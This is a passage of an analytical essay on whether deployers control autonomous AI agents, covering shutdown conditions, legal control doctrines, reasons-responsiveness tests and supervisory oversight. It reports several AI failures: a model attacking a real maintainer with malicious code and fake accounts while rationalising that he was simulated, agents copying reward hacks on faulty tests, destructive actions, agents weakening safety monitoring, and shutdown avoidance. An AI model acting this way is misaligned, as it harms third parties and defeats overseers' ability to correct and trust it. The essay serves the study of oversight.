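Carey and Everitt start from the person's side and ask what has to be true for someone to be safely in charge of shutting a system down. They list three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
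- *Caution*: stopping the system would not, on average, leave the person worse off than a neutral starting point.

They write obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means the person asks for a shutdown and S = 0 means the system has shut down. The "do" means we imagine the person making the request, whether or not they actually would have. The system must therefore be ready to obey even when nobody asks.

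A system is "shutdown instructable" if it stops when asked (obedience), makes sure that the person asks whenever stopping would be better (vigilance), and makes sure that always stopping would not be harmful (caution). Carey and Everitt prove that such a system will not, on average, harm the person. It continues only when the person can expect a result at least as good as stopping, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution guarantees is not harmful.

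Caution is meant to keep an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. For instance, if the agent held the only record of which invoices the wholesaler had paid, the employee could still switch it off but would rarely dare to.

Vigilance in Carey and Everitt's sense is weaker than ordinary vigilance, because it depends on what the person knows. Suppose the employee's screen shows only that the agent is running, and the agent does the wholesaler more good than harm on an average night. The employee then counts as vigilant without doing anything, even on a night when the agent is paying a fraudster. The proof still holds, but it shows only that the result is good on average. A better alarm wouldn't make the employee more vigilant in this sense, but it would let them stop the agent on the right nights.

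Carey and Everitt admit that their conditions require constant supervision, which may be impractical. They consider an alternative called "shutdown alignment", in which a system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user's decision about whether to end the conversation, then does the opposite of what the user tells it. It still stops whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really values. But if the user simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would fail them.

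This contrast resembles the one between the counterfactual and reasons-responsive accounts. Carey and Everitt consider a person in control if the system would still serve them if they changed their mind, and they prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing this test. The chatbot fails this test. A shutdown-aligned system may respond very well to the person's reasons, but the person can't necessarily make it act differently.

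The two can also coincide. If a cautious system is uncertain what the person values, can reliably shut itself down and doesn't always do so, it can be shutdown aligned only by letting the person make an informed request and then following it. So an agent that doesn't already know its deployer's reasons has to leave the deployer in charge to act on them.

Like the off-switch game, these definitions make the right to stop a system depend on the system's dispositions. Carey and Everitt allow for a switch that cuts the power whatever the system chooses. The system then doesn't have to agree to stop, but it can still influence what the person finds out and whether other agents carry on its work. Carey and Everitt also found that none of three earlier methods for building systems with the required dispositions works in general. One of these, "utility indifference", compensates a system for being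 shut down so that it gains nothing by resisting, but the system may still create helpers that don't stop when it does.

### What the law counts as control

Courts also have to decide whether someone who did not intervene was nevertheless in control, and different areas of law give different answers.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is concerned mainly with the right to control. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". The hirer's right to control how a worker does the job is also one factor courts use to distinguish employees, whose wrongs at work their employer must usually pay for, from independent contractors. The right counts even if the hirer never uses it, so a restaurant owner who never enters the kitchen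 still employs the cooks.

If the same test applied to software, the wholesaler would be in control all night, because it has the right to change the agent's instructions whenever it likes. This test resembles the counterfactual account, except that it depends on what the wholesaler was entitled to change, regardless of whether anyone was awake to change it.

A related doctrine, "frolic and detour", limits an employer's liability when an employee leaves their assigned work to do something else. If a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend in another town and hits a cyclist there, the employer may not have to pay. Liability depends on whose purposes the employee was serving, so the doctrine is closer to the reasons-responsive account. Yao applies it to agents that drift from their task without checking with anyone.

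The doctrine has the same weakness as Todd and Tognazzini's case of Tony, since a deployer would owe less the further its agent strayed. Yao partly offsets this by combining the doctrine with strict liability for defective products, which could make the provider pay. Yao also points to a recent Californian law, AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a complete defence.

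In international criminal law, the power to stop someone matters more than the right to do so. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish soldiers' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. The commander must have had effective control of the soldiers, which courts define as "the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut by showing, for example, that the soldiers ignored the commander's orders.

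Buchan and Tsagourias apply this doctrine to autonomous cyber weapons, which they treat as subordinates. They think a commander has effective control of a weapon if the commander can watch it in real time and call off its attacks. In their view, control is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene or, like Stuxnet, operates where the commander can't reach it. Control is absent if the weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's plans. They add that the duty to control a weapon continues after launch, even if its programming was sound.

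The law on war crimes would not apply to a wholesaler's invoice, but its standard is a useful comparison. By this standard, an on-call employee with a working alarm and a reliable button would give the wholesaler control, but a contract saying the wholesaler may stop the agent at any time would not be enough. The standard adds a condition about knowledge to the counterfactual account. Buchan and Tsagourias also favour the view that commanders answer for their own failure to act, not for the crimes themselves. This is similar to Agule's view that drunk drivers are blameworthy because of their earlier fault.

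The European Union's AI Act turns some of the requirements for a shutdown power into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Baum and colleagues note, Article 14 makes human oversight a central safeguard for these systems. Providers have to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, and halt them safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, deployers have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

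An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk in this sense, and the Act's duties take effect in stages, so a deployer has to check which ones apply. Article 14's stop button fits the counterfactual account because it lets a person change what happens next. Article 26 is closer to the tracing condition of meaningful human control because the deployer must find a suitable person before anything goes wrong.

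Baum and colleagues argue that the usual models of oversight assume a system has identifiable points at which a person can step in, whereas an agent produces a stream of small actions that are each harmless on their own. They think deployers should decide in advance what will make the agent stop and call for a person, and that this is arguably in line with Article 14. For the wholesaler, that could mean an automatic halt after three payments in a row to new bank accounts, so that stopping the agent no longer depends on a tired employee noticing the pattern.

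### A button that nobody presses

Suppose a fraudster's hidden instruction makes the agent send every small payment to the wrong account from two in the morning until it finishes at six. About 150 unreviewed payments go astray, and nobody presses the stop button. Even a prompt response, taking 30 minutes to notice the problem and 5 to stop the agent, would have come too late for the first 22 payments, but it would have saved the other 128.

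On the looser version of the counterfactual account, the wholesaler controlled those 128 payments, and the fact that nobody used the button is no excuse. The wholesaler also controlled the first 22, because they would not have gone out if the employee had happened to press the button at two o'clock. On this account, control depends on what pressing the button would have done, whether or not anyone had a reason to press it. It would still be unfair to blame the employee for the first 22, but that has to be explained by what the employee knew.

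On the reasons-responsive account, the button matters only as part of an arrangement that includes the alarm and the employee. If that arrangement would reliably have stopped the agent when there was good reason to, it gave the wholesaler some control even in a year when no such reason came up and nobody pressed the button. But if the log contains hundreds of errors and nobody pressed the button, that is evidence that the arrangement doesn't respond to reasons. The wholesaler can test this by staging an emergency on a few random nights and seeing whether the employee stops the agent.

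On this account, only the agent itself can respond to the wholesaler's reasons when payments go out before anyone can react. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for us to interfere once we have started it, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

To apply the tracing account, we ask why nobody was able to press the button in time. The wholesaler chose to have one person on call, an alarm that takes half an hour to get that person's attention, and payments that nobody can cancel. It could have foreseen that these choices would let about 22 payments through in any emergency. If the employee slept through the alarm, the wholesaler may share the blame for the other 128, especially if it knew that the same person had also worked the day shift.

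The button may even have made the wholesaler more careless. A manager might raise the review limit from €500 to €2,000, reasoning that someone can always stop the agent. If nobody has tested the button, the company may not be able to stop the agent, and the manager has given up the lower limit, which the payment software would have enforced.

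## Evidence on whether current agents act on their deployers' reasons

On the reasons-responsive account, the wholesaler's control overnight depends on whether its agent acts on the wholesaler's reasons. People can test this because, as Baum and colleagues put it, a system that tracks a reason would behave differently if the reason were different.

### Measuring responsiveness

To test an agent this way, give it the same task with a reason present and with it absent, and keep everything else the same. Agents vary from run to run, so each version needs many repetitions. A simple score for the result is

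score = rate of refraining with the reason − rate of refraining without it.

An agent scores 1 if it holds back exactly when the reason applies, 0 if the reason makes no difference, and less than 0 if the reason makes it more likely to go ahead.

Suppose the wholesaler tests three agents on 100 old invoices, using a copy of its accounts. Each agent sees every invoice twice, once with records showing it as paid and once with records showing it as unpaid.

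| Agent | Withholds payment when already paid | Withholds payment when unpaid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.89 |
| B | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.35 |
| C | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

Agent B catches more duplicate invoices than agent A, but mainly because it refuses more invoices of all kinds. Agent C stops every duplicate because it never pays any invoice. A trial that counted only the duplicates caught would rank C first and A last, the reverse of the correct order.

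The score depends on how the test presents the reason. An agent may be tracking the invoice number rather than the debt, so the wholesaler should also vary the numbers, layouts and dates. The wholesaler also can't tell from a low score whether the agent missed the duplicate (a failure of receptivity) or noticed it and paid anyway (a failure of reactivity). It can investigate this by asking the agent about the same cases and comparing the answers with what the agent does.

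### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made this comparison after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it was running a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the challenge. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

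In UK AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, but the conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had set the tasks up incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't thought it necessary to tell the models not to deceive people. Few deployers would combine an impossible task with so much freedom, although some might do so by accident.

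Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for information that would have stopped the model. They replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers paused the run just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications to this summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, testing nine different numbers of clarifications with 25 runs each.

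With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. Its attack rate was the same with fewer clarifications or none, so its score for this reason is about 0. A sample this small could miss a weak effect. If the clarifications had made the model hold back 11% of the time, it would still have attacked in all 25 samples about one time in twenty.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The ban's score is 22/25 − 0/25 = 0.88. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a rule against attacking the maintainer but didn't act on the fact that made the rule necessary. This is a problem for deployers because nobody can write a rule for every fact that might matter. The wholesaler can forbid duplicate payments in advance, but if it forgets to mention the wages, it depends on the agent to see why emptying the account would be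 a bad idea.

The ban might work better or worse in other settings. It appeared in the model's own summary, whereas a deployer would normally put such a limit in its instructions, and the researchers tested it only alongside all 16 clarifications. "Refraining" is also a modest achievement here. Across the ten models in this part of the study, those that stopped attacking usually left in place what they had already done to the maintainer, whereas an employee who realised that she was harming a stranger would be expected to try to undo it.

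### Whether this is receptivity without reactivity

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it said more often than not, after about four clarifications, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. It seems to have recognised the reason and ignored it, like the invoice agent that detects a duplicate and sometimes pays it anyway. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

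But Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed, and a model may answer a short question through a different mechanism from the one it uses deep into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, though they lack the information about its training to settle this. If they are right, we can't infer from what the model recognises when asked that it recognised the same things during the attack.

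Depending on the model, the written reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. In the other runs, the model may never have considered this reason, which would be a failure of receptivity. This isn't certain, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence it.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. It sometimes even treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers collected 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a form of "motivated reasoning",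 probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

Motivated reasoning is hard to classify under either receptivity or reactivity. The model can recognise that it would be harming a real person, but tends to overlook this when it conflicts with the task. By Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard, the mechanism is probably reactive, since the ban made the model hold back 22 times. If reactivity is "all of a piece", the model could also have held back because the maintainer was real, but that possibility is of little use to a deployer if the model attacks every time.

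The results also count against checking an agent by interviewing it. AISI's experiment shows that an agent can answer correctly and still do the wrong thing. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and can correct them in conversation, but that talking to an AI agent may not change its underlying dispositions.

A deployer can also read the agent's reasoning afterwards. Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own and found that its monitor would probably have missed one of them, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate. A wholesaler that reads in the log that an invoice "appears to be a test entry" might also mistake the agent's action for a legitimate one.

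### Results for other models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They recorded the reasons the models gave for stopping short of this.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
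| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out an attack, so counting attacks would not distinguish them. But only Opus 5.5 mainly cited reasons that its deployer would want it to act on. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

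Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than the company's two earlier models. It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's improvement is real, because Mythos 5 suspected that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may have better dispositions, or they may just be better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

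GPT-6 Astra's result could be misleading in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have behaved worse than it would have if it had thought someone could get hurt. Still, the belief that nothing is real is a weak excuse because models form it so easily. OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of the traffic from its own internal use of AI. An invoice agent that mistakes the real accounts for a copy can send money to the wrong place.

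### Responding to the wrong reasons

An agent can also respond strongly to something that is not a good reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

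When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating does not become permissible because a check accepted someone else's cheat, but the agents acted much as if it did.

Some of the experiments added a reason not to cheat while keeping the teammate's cheat the same, so they produce the kind of scores described above.

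| Reason added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit has reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% | 0.28 |
| The test is faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% | 0.42 |
| The test is faulty (gpt-5.6-terra) | 61% | 32% | 0.29 |
| The test is faulty (gpt-5.6-luna) | 95% | 81% | 0.14 |
| One warning from an honest teammate | 76% | 15% | 0.61 |
| Two warnings | 76% | 2.5% | 0.74 |

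All the scores are positive, so the agents did respond to these reasons, but often weakly. The same reason had three times as much effect on gpt-4.1 as on gpt-5.6-luna. The rest of the record also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that agents who see a cheat in the record learn a method that works and also take it as a kind of permission. This may explain why even a rejected cheat was tempting, since the agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test.

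The wholesaler's own log could have a similar effect. If the agent consults past payments when it is unsure about an invoice, it may find a duplicate under €500 that was paid by mistake last month and take the payment as a sign that the wholesaler doesn't mind. Correcting the entry might not be enough, given how little difference the audit made. The wholesaler would do better to hide such entries from the agent or attach an explicit warning to them.

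A deployer could also start a fresh agent every evening to limit the influence of earlier cheating. Within a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% of the time if it had not.

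These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Invoice agents may behave differently, especially if they have an honest way to finish the job.

### Good tracking and rare failures

Some agents did very well in the same experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, under the same pressure that led most of the other agents to cheat. It also never continued the attack in AISI's replay. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the best model in one setting may not be the best in another.

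Some evidence also suggests that agents have become less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports how often models failed a test of destructive actions in live systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 (the model involved in the PocketOS deletion) 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would fail in about two or three of 300 such situations. Mythos Preview also still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

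Incidents as serious as AISI's seem rare in ordinary use, but it is hard to say how rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company first found three among about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious. That makes one in 120 million, but most of those records probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The larger search therefore does not show how often an agent fails when it has the opportunity, which is the rate a deployer needs to know.

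Accuracy figures can mislead the wholesaler in the same way. If one invoice in 1,000 is a duplicate, an agent that pays every duplicate and gets everything else right is 99.9% accurate, and a manager looking at that average would probably be pleased. But the agent scores 0 on responding to duplicates, and over 30 nights it would make about nine wrong payments out of 9,000.

Failures also happen outside tests. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded came from deliberate attempts to cause them. Cases like these show what can go wrong, but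 a wholesaler can't use them to estimate how often it will.

To find that out, the wholesaler has to test its own agent on its own invoices, and even a test with no failures would not prove that the agent never fails. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs of AISI's challenges, but a model that attempted them 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same result. If the wholesaler runs 3,000 trials with duplicate invoices and the agent pays none of them, the wholesaler can be about 95% confident that the agent pays fewer than one duplicate in 1,000. This estimate applies only to duplicates like those in the trials, and only until the provider changes the model.

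## Which account fits long tasks with little supervision

The invoice agent finishes its work every morning, so the wholesaler can change a limit or leave it off every evening. Suppose the wholesaler instead has its agent run the supplier accounts for six weeks and keep borrowing costs down. The agent decides when to pay each invoice, agrees payment dates with suppliers by email, and can hire other agents for jobs such as checking bank details. The finance manager will look at the results at the end of the six weeks.

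### What changes when a task runs for weeks

Harm can come from a combination of things that are each harmless. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines such cases formally. If I is the user's instruction and o₁, …, oₙ are the screens that the agent sees, a case qualifies when

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

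An action counts as harmful here if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is for. Each case combines a fact about a person, a fact about an object and a link between them, all on different pages. For instance, one page might mention a colleague's peanut allergy, another might list peanuts among a cake's ingredients, and a third might show that the cake is for her. A filter that checks one page at a time can't detect the danger. SEAM also includes control versions, which keep the same pages but have the user or requester state the harm in one sentence. Comparing the two versions measures how much worse agents do when they have to infer the harm from the pages.

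An agent's own actions can combine in the same way. In the secretary-agent example from Baum and colleagues, a researcher's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to someone who has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the researcher would allow.

Checking actions one by one won't reveal a harm made up of low-risk actions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends letting AI handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, with human supervision for moderate risks and human decisions for high ones. Under this scheme, such a harm would get no supervision. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against the related mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

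Patterns also take time to appear. Suppose the secretary agent declined 35% of all meeting requests at random. On about one day in eight, it would decline both student requests, which nobody would find strange. It would decline eight or more of the week's ten student requests in only about one week in 200, so eight refusals in a week would be good evidence that something was wrong.

Conditions can change after the deployer's last choice. Paying small suppliers after 60 days may do no harm in the first week, but if their bank cuts their credit in the fourth week, the same delay could put several of them out of business.

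Agents may also hand work to other agents, and instructions can get lost on the way. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it has only a 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% chance of surviving five. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who oversee long chains may start approving requests by habit. It also warns against what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation places people in the chain merely to absorb liability.

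Finally, mistakes can take weeks to surface. If the agent misreads a supplier's discount on the first night, and the supplier sends two invoices a night, the agent will make 84 wrong payments in six weeks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, notes that small early errors can grow into severe failures that are hard to trace. An agent may also reach its goal while taking unnecessary risks, which the usual measures of success don't penalise. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) therefore recommends examining long tasks step by step, and uses a small model to find the step that caused the harm.

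### How the three accounts cope

The counterfactual account applies easily to harm that comes from a pattern of actions. If a rule to pay small suppliers within 30 days would have kept them in business, then on the looser version of the account the wholesaler controlled the harm, even though no single late payment caused it. Discovering the harm late doesn't change this, because control depends on what another choice would have changed.

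Changing conditions are a harder problem for Himmelreich's strict version, which requires an order to work in all relevantly similar situations. By the fourth week, the agent may face a situation unlike anything in the wholesaler's trials. Himmelreich's best reply is that the wholesaler can redirect the agent on any day, so by leaving it running in week four, it accepts the risk at that point. This reply works if somebody at the wholesaler knows that conditions have changed. A finance manager who isn't looking can redirect the agent but doesn't know of any reason to.

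The problem of overdetermination returns when other agents are involved. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses a case from Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake. Any two of the three amounts are enough to poison it, so none of the three could have saved the lake alone. Similarly, agents acting for three wholesalers might each delay paying the same supplier, when two delays are enough to bankrupt it. A defender of the counterfactual account can use Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives each wholesaler a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Van de Poel and Sand suggest another option, which is to ask only whether a party's action makes a difference in some scenario. They admit that this test, which each wholesaler meets, may be too weak.

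The reasons-responsive account handles changing conditions best. If a supplier writes in week four that its bank has cut its credit, a responsive agent will consider paying it sooner, whereas a fixed limit stays the same. On this account, the deployer's control can last throughout the task, but only if the agent keeps responding to reasons. In AISI's replay, a model deep in a long task ignored a reason that it recognised when asked directly.

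The agent can weigh the reasons for and against each payment date and still harm the same ten suppliers by repeatedly paying them late, because the problem appears only when someone adds up the delays. Defenders would answer that the agent has to track distal reasons, such as keeping suppliers in business, over the whole task. The agent can also reason well from an early mistake, as when it records the wrong discount and bases every later payment on that record. A responsive agent should at least reconsider when the supplier complains, so deployers should test whether an agent corrects its earlier mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

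Defenders can treat all the people and machines in a chain of agents as one system. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how such a system can fail even when everyone means well. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition fails because no one person both understands the machine and knows that others will attribute its behaviour to them. A provider's engineers and the wholesaler's finance manager could easily be in the same position.

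Long tasks are hardest for the tracing account, because the deployer can foresee less of what will happen. The wholesaler could hardly have predicted, when it started the agent, that a bank would cut its suppliers' credit in week four. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas helps defenders of the account here. The wholesaler only had to foresee that conditions might change within six weeks, or that an early mistake might spread, and either was a reason to schedule a review. Defenders can trace the harm to the decision not to schedule one. If another agent caused the harm, they can trace it to the wholesaler's decision to let its agent hire others. These replies are convincing, but they make the deployer responsible mainly for how it supervised the agent.

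Van de Poel and Sand, following Robert Goodin, describe responsibility for future outcomes in much the same way. On Goodin's view, to be responsible for an outcome is to "see to it" that it happens, which means making sure that some process will bring it about, periodically checking that the process still works, and changing it if it doesn't. The director of a bus company, for example, has to hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected. A director who does so has done everything this responsibility requires, even if a storm injures passengers.

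The director needs guidance control over these supervisory activities, not over the driving. The wholesaler can therefore avoid the question of whether a provider's model can be the wholesaler's own mechanism. Instead, the finance manager's checking must be reasons-responsive and the wholesaler's own, and it must be able to keep the agent on course under normal circumstances.

### Oversight before and after the agent acts

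Baum and colleagues have made the fullest recent proposal for how to supervise such agents. They begin with a dilemma for *reactive* oversight, in which a person intervenes in response to what the agent does. The secretary agent handles dozens of items an hour, so if the researcher approves each one, she saves no time. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may find a harmful one only after it has done damage.

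To escape the dilemma, they draw on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes the work of someone who oversees an automated process instead of operating it. The supervisor has five functions:

1. Plan what the system should do and how.
2. Teach it the plan, which for an AI agent means configuring and prompting it.
3. Monitor it while it works.
4. Intervene when necessary.
5. Learn from the result.

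The dilemma concerns monitoring and intervening, so Baum and colleagues shift most of the supervisor's work to planning and teaching before the task and learning after it. Managers do something similar with skilled staff when they set goals and later assess the results.

However, skilled staff already know much of what their employer cares about, and they have a personal stake in the outcome. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) considers the job of fixing a failed physics simulation. A scientist knows that what she does now can affect her own future, so it is safer to leave the job to her. An agent has no such stake, and it might get the simulation running by dropping a diagnostic check.

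The deployer therefore has to write down much of what a good employee would already understand. Baum and colleagues call the result a *normative agenda*, a documented statement of the conditions under which the agent works, which the agent can follow and the deployer can check and revise. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary agent might look like this:

- *Purposes*: answer correspondence promptly, but put students before the press.
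- *Authorisation boundaries*: do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the research group.
- *Considerations*: the researcher has a duty to mentor her students, which matters when the rules don't settle a case.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask her before declining a third student in one week.

The triggers bring reactive oversight back at points that the researcher has chosen in advance.

The agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because reasons have exceptions that nobody can list beforehand. For example, the agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not from a journalist who is one of the researcher's long-standing collaborators. The agent has to recognize such exceptions itself, which is demanding. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models judged tidy ethical stories well but struggled to find the morally relevant details in cluttered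 ones. Baum and colleagues therefore want deployers to enforce the agenda with software limits and alarms as well as relying on the agent's training.

After each period of work, the researcher compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specification, running and inspection a spiral, because each round starts from a better agenda. For example, she may have left out that students come first because it seemed obvious, then learned from a week of refusals that she needs to include it. She can also see where the agenda left a choice open, and the students get a chance to object.

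A round can last a single session or many weeks. Short rounds work well when conditions change or mistakes surface late, as long as the researcher inspects faster than harm builds up. The wholesaler's six-week task has only one inspection, at the end, so the finance manager cannot revise anything while it runs.

The proposal combines reasons-responsiveness with prior precaution. While the agent is working, it has to track the reasons in the agenda. The researcher takes precautions by writing the agenda, inspecting the results and making revisions. Baum and colleagues argue that she fulfils her duty to guard against harm through this work. If harm happens anyway, she is still strictly answerable for it.

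They also distinguish four ways in which the cycle can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | A possible case | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits or misstates something that the deployer's role requires | The researcher never mentions her students | The researcher |
| Translation | The system doesn't put the agenda into a form that the agent can follow | The software reduces "students first" to a search for the word "student" | The provider |
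| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda while it works | The agent has the rule about manuscripts but forwards one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | The researcher skips her reviews for a month | The researcher, or the provider if the logs are unreadable |

As in Kiener's account, several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The third row may still understate deployers' responsibility. If the provider has warned that its agent ignores 1% of instructions, a researcher who trusts it with confidential manuscripts also owes an explanation. Baum and colleagues can agree, because they treat the decision to deploy as part of the deployer's duty. They even conclude that deployers should put off high-risk uses of agents until they can supervise them properly. The record so far suggests that deployers can't yet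 do this.

### Whose reasons the agenda contains

Baum and colleagues also answer Veluwenkamp, who argued that if moral reasons belong to nobody in particular, an agent's tracking them doesn't show who controls it. They reply that the reasons in an agenda come from the deployer's roles. Everyone may have a reason to respect confidences, but the researcher has to protect certain manuscripts because of the institution she belongs to, and to mentor certain students because she supervises them. The agent is therefore tracking her reasons.

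This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A bank's role also requires it to prevent fraud, so an agent that refuses a forged invoice tracks the reasons of both the bank and the wholesaler. Who is responsible also seems to depend mostly on the role, since the researcher would have to answer for neglected students whether or not her agent tracked her reasons. Veluwenkamp could accept this because he already prefers to determine who is responsible by something other than tracking.

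### Four tests of the proposal

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues admit that their conditions make this illusion easier to detect but don't prevent it. The researcher can test whether she has control by changing one line of the agenda. If she adds that students come first and the agent still declines eight out of ten of them, the agenda isn't giving her control.

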